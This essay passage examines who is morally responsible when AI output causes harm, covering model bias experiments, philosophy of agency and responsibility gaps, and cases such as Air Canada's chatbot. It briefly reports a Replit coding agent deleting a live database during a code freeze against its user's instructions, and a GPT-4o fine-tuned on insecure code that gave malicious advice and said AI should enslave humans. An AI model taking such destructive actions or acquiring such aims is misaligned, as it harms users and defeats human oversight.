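AlDahoul and colleagues found that the large models responded mostly to national income. The models' preference for the southern requester was weak or absent when the two countries were equally rich. Claude also declined to choose in about 3 per cent of its responses, typically because deciding on nationality alone would be discriminatory. In a second test, the four requesters came from one country but differed in rank. GPT-4o chose the doctoral student in all but one of 1,568 decisions, whereas Claude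 tended to favour the tenured professor when the request was for a CV.

These preferences may matter less in ordinary use. In a pilot study, the researchers gave the models one request at a time, and every model approved every request. The slant appeared only when the models had to turn somebody down. The prompts also contained little information apart from nationality and rank, so a model that answered had little else to go on, whereas a real file would contain more. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the differences came from the models' size, their training data or the values their makers had trained in.

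Not every bias in a model's answers reflects a value. Llama's choices changed enormously when the southern requester moved to the top of the list, and sensitivity to list order is not a moral view. But the experiment does show that factors other than the user's request influence the answer, and that they can decide who gets something.

### When an agent does what its user forbade

Agents have also acted against their instructions. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible.

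AI developers and lawmakers have written rules for models that might undermine human control, which nobody does for spreadsheets. According to Singhal, OpenAI's safety framework covers a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards, and Google DeepMind's covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. A California law treats a model's deception of its developer, outside testing, as a critical safety incident if it gets around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

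An agent that breaks an instruction hasn't necessarily acquired a goal of its own. A builder who knocks down a wall you told him to keep may simply be trying to finish your extension. Lemkin's agent may likewise have been pursuing the task he gave it, badly and with too much access.

An experiment that Singhal cites is harder to explain in this way. Researchers further trained GPT-4o on a narrow set of insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious advice on unrelated questions and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The training examples contained no instructions to do either. A model can therefore acquire tendencies that neither its maker nor its user chose, as well as those its maker gave it deliberately.

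So the second claim is false, at least if "aims" includes the standing tendencies that shape an answer. If "aims" means only goals in the full sense, the evidence is weaker, and the definition of a goal becomes important.

### Having a goal without being answerable

The philosopher Christian List defines an intentional agent in a way that doesn't depend on consciousness. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he says that such an agent represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get some meets all three conditions. List argues that companies and states can meet them too, because economists and political scientists can't explain what they do without treating them as having beliefs and goals.

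By this standard, an agent repairing a website very probably has a goal, because it keeps a record of what is broken, compares that with what the site should do, and tries another method when the first one fails. A chatbot that answers yes or no to a single question barely qualifies, even if both use the same model. The first claim, that AI has no aims at all, is therefore false of many agents in this functional sense. Reserving the word "aim" for a conscious wish would avoid this objection, but it would make the claim much harder to test.

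A goal in the functional sense isn't enough for responsibility. Many animals have goals, but a fox doesn't deserve blame for raiding a henhouse. The second premise of the everyday argument is that responsibility also requires a conscience. Philosophers disagree about how much more than a goal responsibility requires, and whether a machine could have it.

Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006) starts from a traditional account of action with five conditions. An agent must have an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention to act. The agent must do something outwardly, the internal state must cause that behaviour, the behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone whom it can help or harm. Computers meet the last four conditions fairly easily. For example, a program that switches off a life-support machine has an effect on someone.

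Johnson argues that computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states, and that even if we called their internal states mental, they would still lack an intention to act that arises from freedom. Johnson illustrates this with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary and each have a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack doesn't. The difference is that John freely formed an intention to act.

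Some computer systems behave unpredictably, which one could call a kind of freedom. Johnson replies that we can't know whether it resembles human freedom in the way that matters, and concludes that computers can never be independent moral agents. But if we can't know whether the two are alike, we can't rule it out, so the reply supports a more cautious conclusion. The argument also requires human choices to be free in a sense that many philosophers reject, including many who think people deserve blame for what they do.

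The rest of Johnson's account doesn't depend on this. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a battle. Nobody sets it off at that moment, but it explodes because a designer made it to do so and soldiers buried it. Johnson thinks that the designer, the device and the user all belong in the moral assessment, and that the same is true of a program that learns. If its designer and user can't predict exactly what it will do, they are putting other people at risk, and their ignorance is no excuse. This gives some support to the modest conclusion but none to the strong one, since the moral assessment includes the designer as much as the user.

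Other writers think AI systems lack the consciousness that moral agency requires. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, argues that it is irrational to praise or censure something that can't feel anything like pride or shame. This fits how we behave, since people who get angry at a printer don't expect it to feel sorry. But there is no agreed test for consciousness, and Anthropic has itself raised the possibility that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. An argument about who is responsible for a cancelled grant would be weak if it depended on first settling whether the AI is conscious.

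Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid the question with what they call "mind-less morality", which defines agency without reference to a mind. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which we describe it. An agent is good if all its actions stay within a moral threshold and evil if any action crosses it. For a fraud detector, the threshold might be one false accusation per thousand claimants.

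Floridi and Sanders say explicitly that a moral agent in their sense need not be responsible for anything, so their claim does not reject the second premise, although it sounds as if it does. They would let us call a fraud detector evil and repair or scrap it, while blaming only people. Much of their disagreement with Johnson is therefore about the word "agent". Their usage is convenient for engineers who want to compare systems, but calling a program evil might encourage an institution to stop asking who was responsible for buying it.

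### What ChatGPT knew about the grants

List offers the most useful test for institutional cases. To be fit to be held responsible, an entity must meet three conditions. It must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. It must have the information needed to assess the choices, or reasonable access to it. And it must control which option it takes. List thinks some companies meet all three conditions. A well-run company has procedures for deciding what is permissible, and outsiders can challenge its actions with reasons and get reasons back.

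In 2021 List saw a wide gap between systems that pursue goals and systems that make moral judgements. Chatbots have since narrowed it, at least on the surface. They can discuss whether a decision is fair, and some refuse requests and explain why. But it is doubtful that they make moral judgements reliably. In Okumura's experiment, models that pointed out a flaw in the evidence when asked for an academic assessment usually omitted it when asked for practical advice. A person whose scruples depended on how a request was framed would not seem to have a firm conscience, though we would still blame them.

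The other two conditions are easier to apply. ChatGPT had a short description of each humanities grant and no access to the application. Fox didn't tell it that a yes could end someone's funding. ChatGPT had some control over its answers but none over the terminations, which Fox and Cavanaugh could have stopped at any point. By List's test, it wasn't fit to be held responsible for the terminations, however good or bad its moral reasoning was. The same is true of Copilot and the invented football match, because Copilot had no control over what went into the police briefing.

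This way of excusing the machine depends on how people used the tool and doesn't require any view about consciousness or free will. An agent would come much closer to meeting the second and third conditions if it could open every file, knew what a refusal would do to the applicant and had the authority to send the letter.

Some philosophers think that no machine could ever be responsible for what it does. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that robots can't have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires, because they are engineered. List compares a system's designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison is not very close, because parents can't choose their child's values from a document, test thousands of versions or retrain the child after a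 complaint. Designers' far greater control is a reason to hold them responsible for more, but it doesn't rule out that something they make could be responsible too.

List concludes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself, or a legal representative who takes over its responsibility, is fit to be held responsible. Otherwise people could escape the consequences of a harmful decision by saying that "the algorithm did it". *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring a system to be moral is too demanding, since there are other ways to check its quality. The objection is reasonable for most office tools, which an institution can test against known cases without making them moral agents.

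### A borrowed conscience

Singhal accepts that models exercise something like judgement but argues that it belongs to the people who wrote the training data, ranked the outputs and drafted the guiding principles. Their judgement continues to shape what the model does, much as a speed bump still slows drivers after its engineer has gone home. Singhal calls this "a conscience on loan". When a model misbehaves, Singhal would trace the failure to those people and to whoever prompted, configured and deployed it.

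The "conscience fallacy" of the title is the belief that a system is safe because someone has built a conscience into its most visible part. Singhal has the developers' own safety frameworks in mind, but a college could make the same mistake by no longer checking applications because the supplier had trained the chatbot to be honest and careful. Even a chatbot with excellent values would have only the text the clerk pasted in. It couldn't tell that a page was missing, or that the bursar would treat a tentative sentence as a finding.

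This explains where a model's judgement comes from more accurately than the claim that it all comes from the user, but it is less convincing as proof that the judgement isn't the model's own. People also get their consciences from parents, teachers and books, and we usually still consider an adult's honesty her own. The contributors aren't all human, either, since Anthropic's constitution lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Singhal also grants that training changes what the contributors provide and sometimes produces behaviour that none of them expected.

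Tracing responsibility back through everyone who contributed could also spread it so thinly that nobody would notice their share. Some of what ChatGPT produced about the Dutch colonial house may come from something a person wrote on a forgotten web page about Albany. Singhal argues that people should be held responsible according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. The web page's writer had none of these where the grant was concerned. Fox had the authority and the ability, and could have got the knowledge by opening the application.

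Singhal's case ultimately relies on the fourth claim, that a model may take part in an action but only people and institutions can be held accountable for it.

### Could the law make an AI answer?

The fourth claim describes current institutions, which can change. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that the robots could be responsible for compensating for damage they caused. The following year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed it, said manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines.

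Legal personhood for AI also faces religious objections. According to a paper by Islam, Jewish, Christian and Muslim traditions all connect moral agency with intention and accountability, and treat artefacts as instruments. On this view, anyone who made software a legal person would be misunderstanding what a person is.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think this is the wrong way to approach the question. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign to solve practical problems, and argue that some can be assigned without the others. An AI could be subject to sanctions without having a vote, and nobody would need to decide whether it was conscious. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which makes AI and so has a stake in who is held responsible for it.

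Leibo and colleagues model limited legal personality for AI agents on maritime law. A ship can cause great damage while its owners hide abroad behind a chain of companies, so courts allow a claimant to sue the ship itself. If no owner appears to defend it, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimant from the proceeds. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms somebody, there may be nobody left to sue. If the agent had limited legal personality, a court could seize its money or shut down its software.

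This is a good answer to the objection from the nature of persons, because nobody thinks a ship has a soul. It is also a fair reply to the fourth claim in its most general form, since it describes a way to impose sanctions on a machine. But it provides only liability, which gets the claimant paid without requiring anyone to believe that the ship feels remorse.

Legal personhood for AI would do very little for the people harmed in the cases described so far. The student who was refused £800 can already complain to a college that has an address, a bank account and officers who can explain themselves. A chatbot with legal personality but no money would be a worse defendant, and the college could blame it. Sharkey's worry is well founded in such cases. Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems whose owners are dead or untraceable, and their argument does not justify extending personhood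 to a tool that an institution has chosen and can switch off.

### What remains of the premise

The fourth claim therefore correctly describes the present situation, since nobody can currently make a chatbot answer for a refused grant. The third claim, about moral understanding, remains open. The second is false, which undermines the strong conclusion that the user alone is responsible. If the maker's training also shaped the output, one can't rule out the maker's responsibility simply by saying that the tool had no purposes but the user's. Whether the maker did anything wrong is a separate question.

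The modest conclusion, that the machine isn't responsible, is better supported, though the fourth claim can't support it alone. Someone can be beyond punishment and still be to blame, like a drunk driver who dies in the crash he caused. The modest conclusion also doesn't depend on the machine having no aims or conscience. In the cases so far, it is enough that the system lacked the information to judge what was at stake and had no power over the final decision. That excuse will weaken if institutions give agents the whole file and the authority to decide. Such an agent might one day deserve part of the blame, and the officials who gave it that authority would still have to answer for doing so.

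## Whether the people involved had enough control and knowledge to be responsible

People who handled an AI output sometimes say that they, like the machine, lacked the information or power to be responsible. In the college example, the clerk can say that nobody understands why a chatbot writes what it writes, and the bursar can say that nobody mentioned a chatbot. To answer these excuses, the everyday argument needs its third premise, that people in the organisation chose to act on the output and could have examined it.

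This premise relies on two conditions that philosophers have placed on responsibility since Aristotle, who thought that both force and ignorance could excuse people. The *control condition* is that the person could decide whether to act and had a real alternative. The *knowledge condition* is that the person knew what they were doing, or at least could and should have found out. Philosophers disagree about whether it is enough that the person could and should have found out.

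The clerk, as operator, had no control over what the chatbot wrote but decided what went into the memo. The clerk knew where the paragraph came from and had the application open. The bursar, as decision-maker, had the most direct power over the student and could have left the memo unsigned. But the bursar knew the least about the tool, and did not know that a chatbot had written part of the memo. The college chose the tool and set the workload, and its managers knew how little time they had allowed.

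### The argument for a responsibility gap

With ordinary machines, whoever has control is responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gives the example of a candle. If you burn your house down while using one properly, you are responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks machines that learn make responsibility harder to assign in this way. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation.

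The general argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can predict what it will do.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so its maker can no longer predict or fully check its behaviour.
3. In more and more settings nobody can supervise the machine either, because it works too fast, has better information than its operator or would cost too much to watch.
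4. Society will keep using these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

So machines will cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

The second step does not apply to Robodebt, which used fixed rules. It applies better to chatbots, whose makers can't foresee every answer even though they usually fix the model's parameters before release.

The argument's third step fails for most institutions. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places that have no pathologist. In a footnote, he dismisses the idea of having an expert verify each diagnosis, because nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert. That may be true of a remote clinic, but people mostly use chatbots to save time, in offices full of staff who can open a file and check the output. The situation Matthias set aside is therefore normal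 in a college or a benefits agency.

The college could still say that checking would cost too much, one of the reasons in the third step, but somebody at the college decided how much to spend. If it can't afford to check its refusals, it could write to the student and ask about the second house.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own, and considers who could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and a system that learns may make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but didn't control whom it attacked, if it really chooses its own targets. Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow compares such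 weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible for their actions. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

Sparrow's discussion of the programmers supports the third premise of the everyday argument. He says that if the makers disclose a weakness, whoever uses the weapon anyway takes on the responsibility. By the same reasoning, a university can't pass the blame back to a detector's maker if it accuses a student on the detector's report alone after the maker has warned against this.

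He also accepts that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid the problem for now, but adds a harder case in which a fighter pilot's display uses AI to label other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides to fire, but the label is wrong. Like the bursar, the pilot makes the final decision using information that a machine produced. But the pilot has seconds to act and perhaps no other source of information, while the bursar could have asked for the student's application and decided the next morning. An institution that hides the evidence from its officials, or gives them no time to look at it, puts them closer to the pilot's position.

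### What a gap would leave missing

People who have suffered a serious wrong often want to see someone punished. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a *retribution gap*, which *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) explains as a situation where people want punishment but no culpable wrongdoer can be found. They may then choose a scapegoat.

But blame is only one of the things that can be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps:

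- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame, as when an automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own conduct to each other. A doctor may be unable to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software.
- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

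The Dutch childcare affair involved a gap in public accountability, because parents who asked what was missing from their files often got no answer. Someone could still have been to blame. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain, automation takes discretion away from the caseworker who meets the citizen and gives it to programmers and data analysts, some of them working for private contractors, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks, who found that contractors running welfare systems for American states were sometimes unable or unwilling to explain what had gone wrong. Citizens in that position need records and a right to reasons, because finding someone to blame would not by itself tell them why they lost their benefits.

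### Doubts about the gap

Himmelreich thinks the argument about weapons relies on a mistake about control. On his account, a person controls an outcome if they could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would happen if they gave it and would not happen if they didn't. A commander who sends an autonomous aircraft to patrol a region controls whether anyone is at risk of being bombed, but not whether the aircraft bombs one particular column of soldiers, because in a similar situation it might have picked another target. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer's lack of control over which captive dies does not excuse the killing.

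The bursar has more control than the commander, because this particular student loses the grant only if the bursar signs. Whoever acts on a model's output controls that decision, even with no control over the model, so unexamined reliance is a poor example of a responsibility gap.

Michigan's benefits agency fits Himmelreich's analysis better, because its program issued many fraud findings that no staff member adopted. But people at the agency had decided to let the program do this, so they controlled whether claimants would be exposed to false findings. They could also have predicted many of the errors, because the program worked largely by fixed rules.

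Himmelreich considers only control and sets the knowledge condition aside, but a person can have full control over a decision without knowing that it is based on a falsehood.

Other philosophers doubt that the gap exists, or that it matters. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process, so new technology need not create a gap. Peter Königs questions why a gap would be a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that we accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Danaher himself argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some gaps are welcome, because a machine could relieve people of choices in which every option is terrible.

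None of this does much to excuse a careless institution. The comparison with bridges applies only when people have taken reasonable precautions, and nobody took any when Fox pasted ChatGPT's explanations into the lists of grants to cancel. Refusing a student £800 because of a house that doesn't exist is simply a mistake, with nothing tragic about it.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (published online in 2024), reaches the opposite conclusion to Matthias. He thinks AI leaves us with too many responsible people. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener holds that the driver owes them an answer because he caused a type of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. He calls this *strict answerability*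 because it requires no fault.

When a self-driving car kills someone, many people may have had enough control and knowledge to be responsible, including engineers, testers, regulators and the car's owner. Kiener thinks this creates a dilemma, because in practice nobody can hold them all to account, and it would be arbitrary to single out a few. Institutions face a milder version of the problem. The college used its authority over the student, so the student can reasonably go to the college first and leave it to find out what the clerk and the supplier did.

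A critic could object that the culpability gap would remain, since many people might owe an explanation without any of them deserving blame. Kiener replies that a fair system of giving answers might leave little need for blame, except where the answers reveal fault. This reply is more convincing for a freak accident than for Robodebt, where an explanation alone would probably not satisfy the families.

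### Not knowing and not finding out

Ignorance is a better excuse than lack of control for most people who adopt AI output, but only if the ignorance isn't their own fault. Holly Smith discussed a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor doesn't know the treatment is dangerous, because he hasn't kept up with his medical journals. Philosophers call it *culpable ignorance* when someone doesn't know something because they failed to find out.

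People who rely on unexamined output usually know that it is unchecked, even if they don't know that it is false. The clerk knows that nobody has checked the claim about the second house, and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox hadn't reviewed the grant applications. A person who knows that an output is unchecked, and that such outputs are sometimes wrong, is knowingly risking somebody else's money or reputation, so blaming them doesn't require a theory of culpable ignorance.

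Whether someone who never noticed the risk is to blame depends on the theory of responsibility. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that such a person is to blame only if the ignorance resulted from knowingly neglecting a duty earlier. Suppose a clerk harms a student because she doesn't know that chatbots invent facts. On this view, she is to blame for the harm only if she is to blame for not knowing, perhaps because she skipped a training session. If she sincerely thought the session was optional, we have to ask whether she was to blame for thinking so, and keep going back until we find something she did that she knew was wrong. If there was no such act, she isn't to blame at all. Rosen adds that we can seldom be confident that there was one.

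George Sher disagrees. In one of his examples, a woman collecting her children from school gets caught up in a problem there and forgets that her dog is in a hot car. She never knowingly neglects the dog, but most people would still blame her. On this kind of view, she is to blame if she should have remembered and was able to. Rosen's side can answer that blaming her is unfair, because nothing came to mind that would have prompted her to act differently.

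Zimmerman and Rosen's view has the awkward implication that an official who worries about a list and signs it anyway is to blame, while a colleague who has never worried about a list may not be. They could accept this and say that the colleague has a bad character but did nothing blameworthy on this occasion. That reply is consistent, but an institution that adopted the principle would give its staff a reason not to question the lists they sign.

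In practice the two sides would often agree, because office staff get many reminders to check. ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes. Staff may have a rule requiring them to open the file, and previous complaints on their desks. The officials who ran Robodebt had numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. Someone who ignores reminders like these has probably knowingly neglected to check at some point. The dispute matters more for a new clerk whose manager has called the tool reliable, and there the strict view leads us to ask what the manager knew.

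After attending the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to Nazi death camps, Hannah Arendt wrote of the "banality of evil". As Yacobi (2025) summarises her view in *Moral Limits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, evil often comes from a failure to think critically or to question. She did not regard this failure as an excuse. Eichmann's crimes were on a vastly greater scale than the refusal of a grant, but he knew where the trains were going, so his failure to think was not ignorance of the facts. "I didn't think" can therefore describe two different failings. A clerk may not know that a paragraph is false, or may know that each refusal leaves a student short of rent and never think about it. Only the first can count as ignorance. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, warn that a person who seems to be in control of a system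 can become an instrument of "purposes they have ceased to examine".

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in 1980. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought that individual officials were still responsible, though not all equally, and that they should answer for their own contributions unless they could show that they had acted from ignorance or under compulsion.

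Sometimes somebody is to blame, but outsiders don't have the evidence to tell who. In the humanities grants case, it took thousands of documents and sworn testimony to discover that anybody had used ChatGPT. Better records would largely solve this problem.

The question is harder when everyone's part seems too small to blame. Suppose five officials handle an accusation, and each skips the check because the other four will presumably do it. If any one check would have stopped the accusation, each official could have prevented the harm alone, so none of them can say that their own failure made no difference. Kiener, following Zimmerman, rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people become involved. The officials have a better excuse if two of them had to object before anything would change, because one objection would have achieved nothing, but they could still have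 talked to each other.

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes tracing the human decisions behind an AI system from its original objective to its use. Each person's responsibility would depend on how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. The clerk who asked about this particular student would rank high on both. But Hilbert accepts that it is unsettled how much responsibility each party bears when many people build one system.

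### Can an organisation be to blame?

According to *Uncovering the gap*, AI responsibility gaps come down either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a collective can be responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that it can be. Part of their case is that a group's judgement can differ from the judgements of most of its members. Suppose three people on a college panel must refuse a grant if the student's parents own a particular second house and the house is valuable enough to count. One member believes both things, another believes only that the parents own the house, and the third believes only that it is valuable enough. If the panel votes on each condition separately, it will find that both are met and refuse the grant, although two of its three members think the conditions for refusal are not met.

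| | Is there a second house? | Is it valuable enough? | Refuse the grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each question and follows its rule, it must refuse the grant, although two of its three members think the student should have it. The refusal results partly from the voting procedure, which the college could change. List's three conditions for responsibility can therefore apply to the college as well as to its staff.

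Critics reply that an organisation can't feel guilt, and that punishing it hurts other people. Australian taxpayers, including some of the victims, pay for the Robodebt settlements. This is a good reason to be careful about fines, but blaming an organisation can also mean demanding that it admit the wrong and change the procedure, and it can do both. Blaming the college adds a party that can still put things right after the clerk and the bursar have left, without clearing either of them.

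### Three cases

A benefits office tells a clerk to suspend payments to anyone with a fraud score above 80. If the office gives her only the scores, she has little knowledge and not much control, and most of the blame belongs to the manager who gave the order. Blaming her alone would make her a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame for an automated system she barely controlled. But if she can see a claimant's payslips, and they show that the claimant reported everything correctly, she knows that the suspension is wrong. Her excuse then depends on what she risks by objecting. Fear of losing her job is a serious excuse for obeying the order, but a much weaker one for not sending her manager a two-line email about the payslips. If the clerk says nothing, the manager is still just as much to blame.

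Suppose a manager signs a list of 200 people to accuse of fraud, without knowing that a colleague made it with a chatbot. She has full control over whether the accusations go out. Not knowing about the AI is a weaker excuse than it may seem, because accusing 200 people requires evidence no matter who or what drew up the list. If she didn't ask for any, signing was careless, just as it would have been if her colleague had made the list by hand.

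Suppose instead that she compared some of the names with their files, and that 20 of the 200 accusations were wrong. A random sample of 10 files would miss every error about a third of the time, and a sample of 30 would do so only about 3 per cent of the time. So she could have made a serious effort to check and still, by bad luck, found no errors.

The manager would also have looked for different errors if she had known about the chatbot. Human colleagues rarely invent a letter from an employer, so she might reasonably have checked the sums but not whether the letters existed. The colleague who hid the source deserves much of the blame for that kind of error. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) discusses people whom an AI agent hires without telling them that the job is part of a crime, and thinks that their liability probably depends on what they knew. The manager's moral position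 is similar, except that her job includes asking where the work came from.

The last case is a reviewer who opens the file, compares it with the output, has the training and time to do so properly, and still misses an error. He had control, but he didn't know about the error despite doing what he reasonably could to find it, so he isn't to blame. He is like Williams's lorry driver. He owes the person he harmed an explanation and probably an apology. The organisation should correct the decision and may have to pay compensation.

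If people examined the output, and the organisation had tested the tool and staffed the work properly, there may be nobody to blame. That would be a culpability gap, as when a skilled forger deceives a careful official. Because the gap depends on people having examined the output, those who didn't examine theirs can't use it as an excuse.

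## How blame is moved to the machine, the employee or the victim

Suppose the student who lost the £800 grant complains. The college could reply that the chatbot made a mistake. It could write that an "independent assessment" had found the student ineligible, which suggests that someone considered the case. It could refer the student to a helpline whose staff can't reopen a file. It could discipline the clerk but keep the two-minute limit per application. It could even say that a careful applicant would have mentioned that their parents owned only one house.

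All these replies leave out the managers who chose the tool and set the workload. Somebody is usually to blame for the result of an unexamined output, but people often blame a machine or someone else instead.

### Blaming the computer

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers would make it easier for people to avoid answering for harm, and described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to them. Three are the problem of many hands, the habit of treating bugs as nobody's fault, and licence terms that let companies own software without being liable for it. The fourth is the *computer as scapegoat*, where people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent and lose sight of the people who ought to answer for the harm.

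Nissenbaum used an account of blame on which a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. A computer is therefore a scapegoat when someone treats it as the culprit and, as a result, a person whose faulty action contributed to the harm escapes attention. Cooper and colleagues allow that whoever blames the computer may be honestly confused or deliberately evasive.

An institution can report that its software failed without making the software a scapegoat. A police force, for example, can admit that Copilot's output included a football match that never took place, and then explain why no officer looked up the fixture.

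### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada made the best-known attempt to blame a chatbot, in a dispute over a bereavement fare. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked on the airline's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights there and back and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

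Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, a phrase now often attributed to the airline. Taken literally, the airline's argument would also have excused it for mistakes by its human staff.

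Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

On Rivers's reading, this was scapegoating, because the airline's argument left out whoever put the chatbot on the website without checking that its answers matched the policy. The argument failed for much the same reason as the American government's attempt to blame ChatGPT for the humanities grants. But the case is a weak precedent, because a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada, represented by an employee, relied on contract terms without producing them. A company with a well-prepared defence might do better.

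Air Canada also blamed the customer, arguing that Moffatt could have found the mistake by following the link in the chatbot's reply, which led to a page with the correct policy.

Moffatt's case complicates the everyday argument that people are responsible for harm they could have prevented by checking. Moffatt could have avoided losing money by checking the AI output before acting on it. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another isn't, and that the airline hadn't explained why they should have to compare the two.

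The principle should therefore apply only to people who had a duty to check. The clerk and the bursar had that duty because they were using the college's authority over someone else. Moffatt did not, having risked no one else's money and relied on what the airline had published about its own fares. Without this condition, an institution could use the principle to blame almost anyone it had misinformed.

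### Laundering a decision

An institution can also prepare its excuse before anything goes wrong. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) compares this with money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of an honest business.

In their main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do so. To avoid her colleagues' anger, she hands the decision to a committee whose members, she knows, want the subject gone. When its defenders complain, she tells them the committee decided.

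Their definition has five conditions, which in plainer words are:

1. Someone is morally responsible for a certain area of decisions.
2. They make sure that some other process, person or body helps to cause what happens there.
3. They present it, openly or by implication, as neutral, reliable or something similar.
4. This hides how much they caused themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for what they are responsible for.

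The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. A department head who believes in letting colleagues decide might also know how they will vote. But she only has to explain why she let them decide, and she can do that truthfully.

Laundering a decision is wrong even if the decision is good. The subject may have deserved to go, but the head's colleagues were entitled to know her real reasons, and the committee kept them from asking.

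Rubel and colleagues compare two practices at the ride-hailing company Uber that differ in this way. Uber's app reminds drivers that they are close to their earnings target, which encourages them to keep working. Some drivers find this manipulative, but Uber has openly explained the tactic, so it isn't laundering. The app also tells drivers when to expect "surge" fares, which are higher because many passengers want rides and few drivers are working. Drivers who respond sometimes find only normal fares. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of surge pricing, "The market is setting the price." But Uber had decided what counted as a surge and used the prospect of one to get drivers onto the road, and Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering.

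They reach the same verdict on Facebook, whose automated system let advertisers target users in antisemitic categories in 2017. Facebook answered that it had never intended or anticipated this. That case seems less clear, because everyone knew that Facebook had built the system, and the company promised to deal with the problem. Its answer was incomplete, but it is hard to say whom it misled about Facebook's role.

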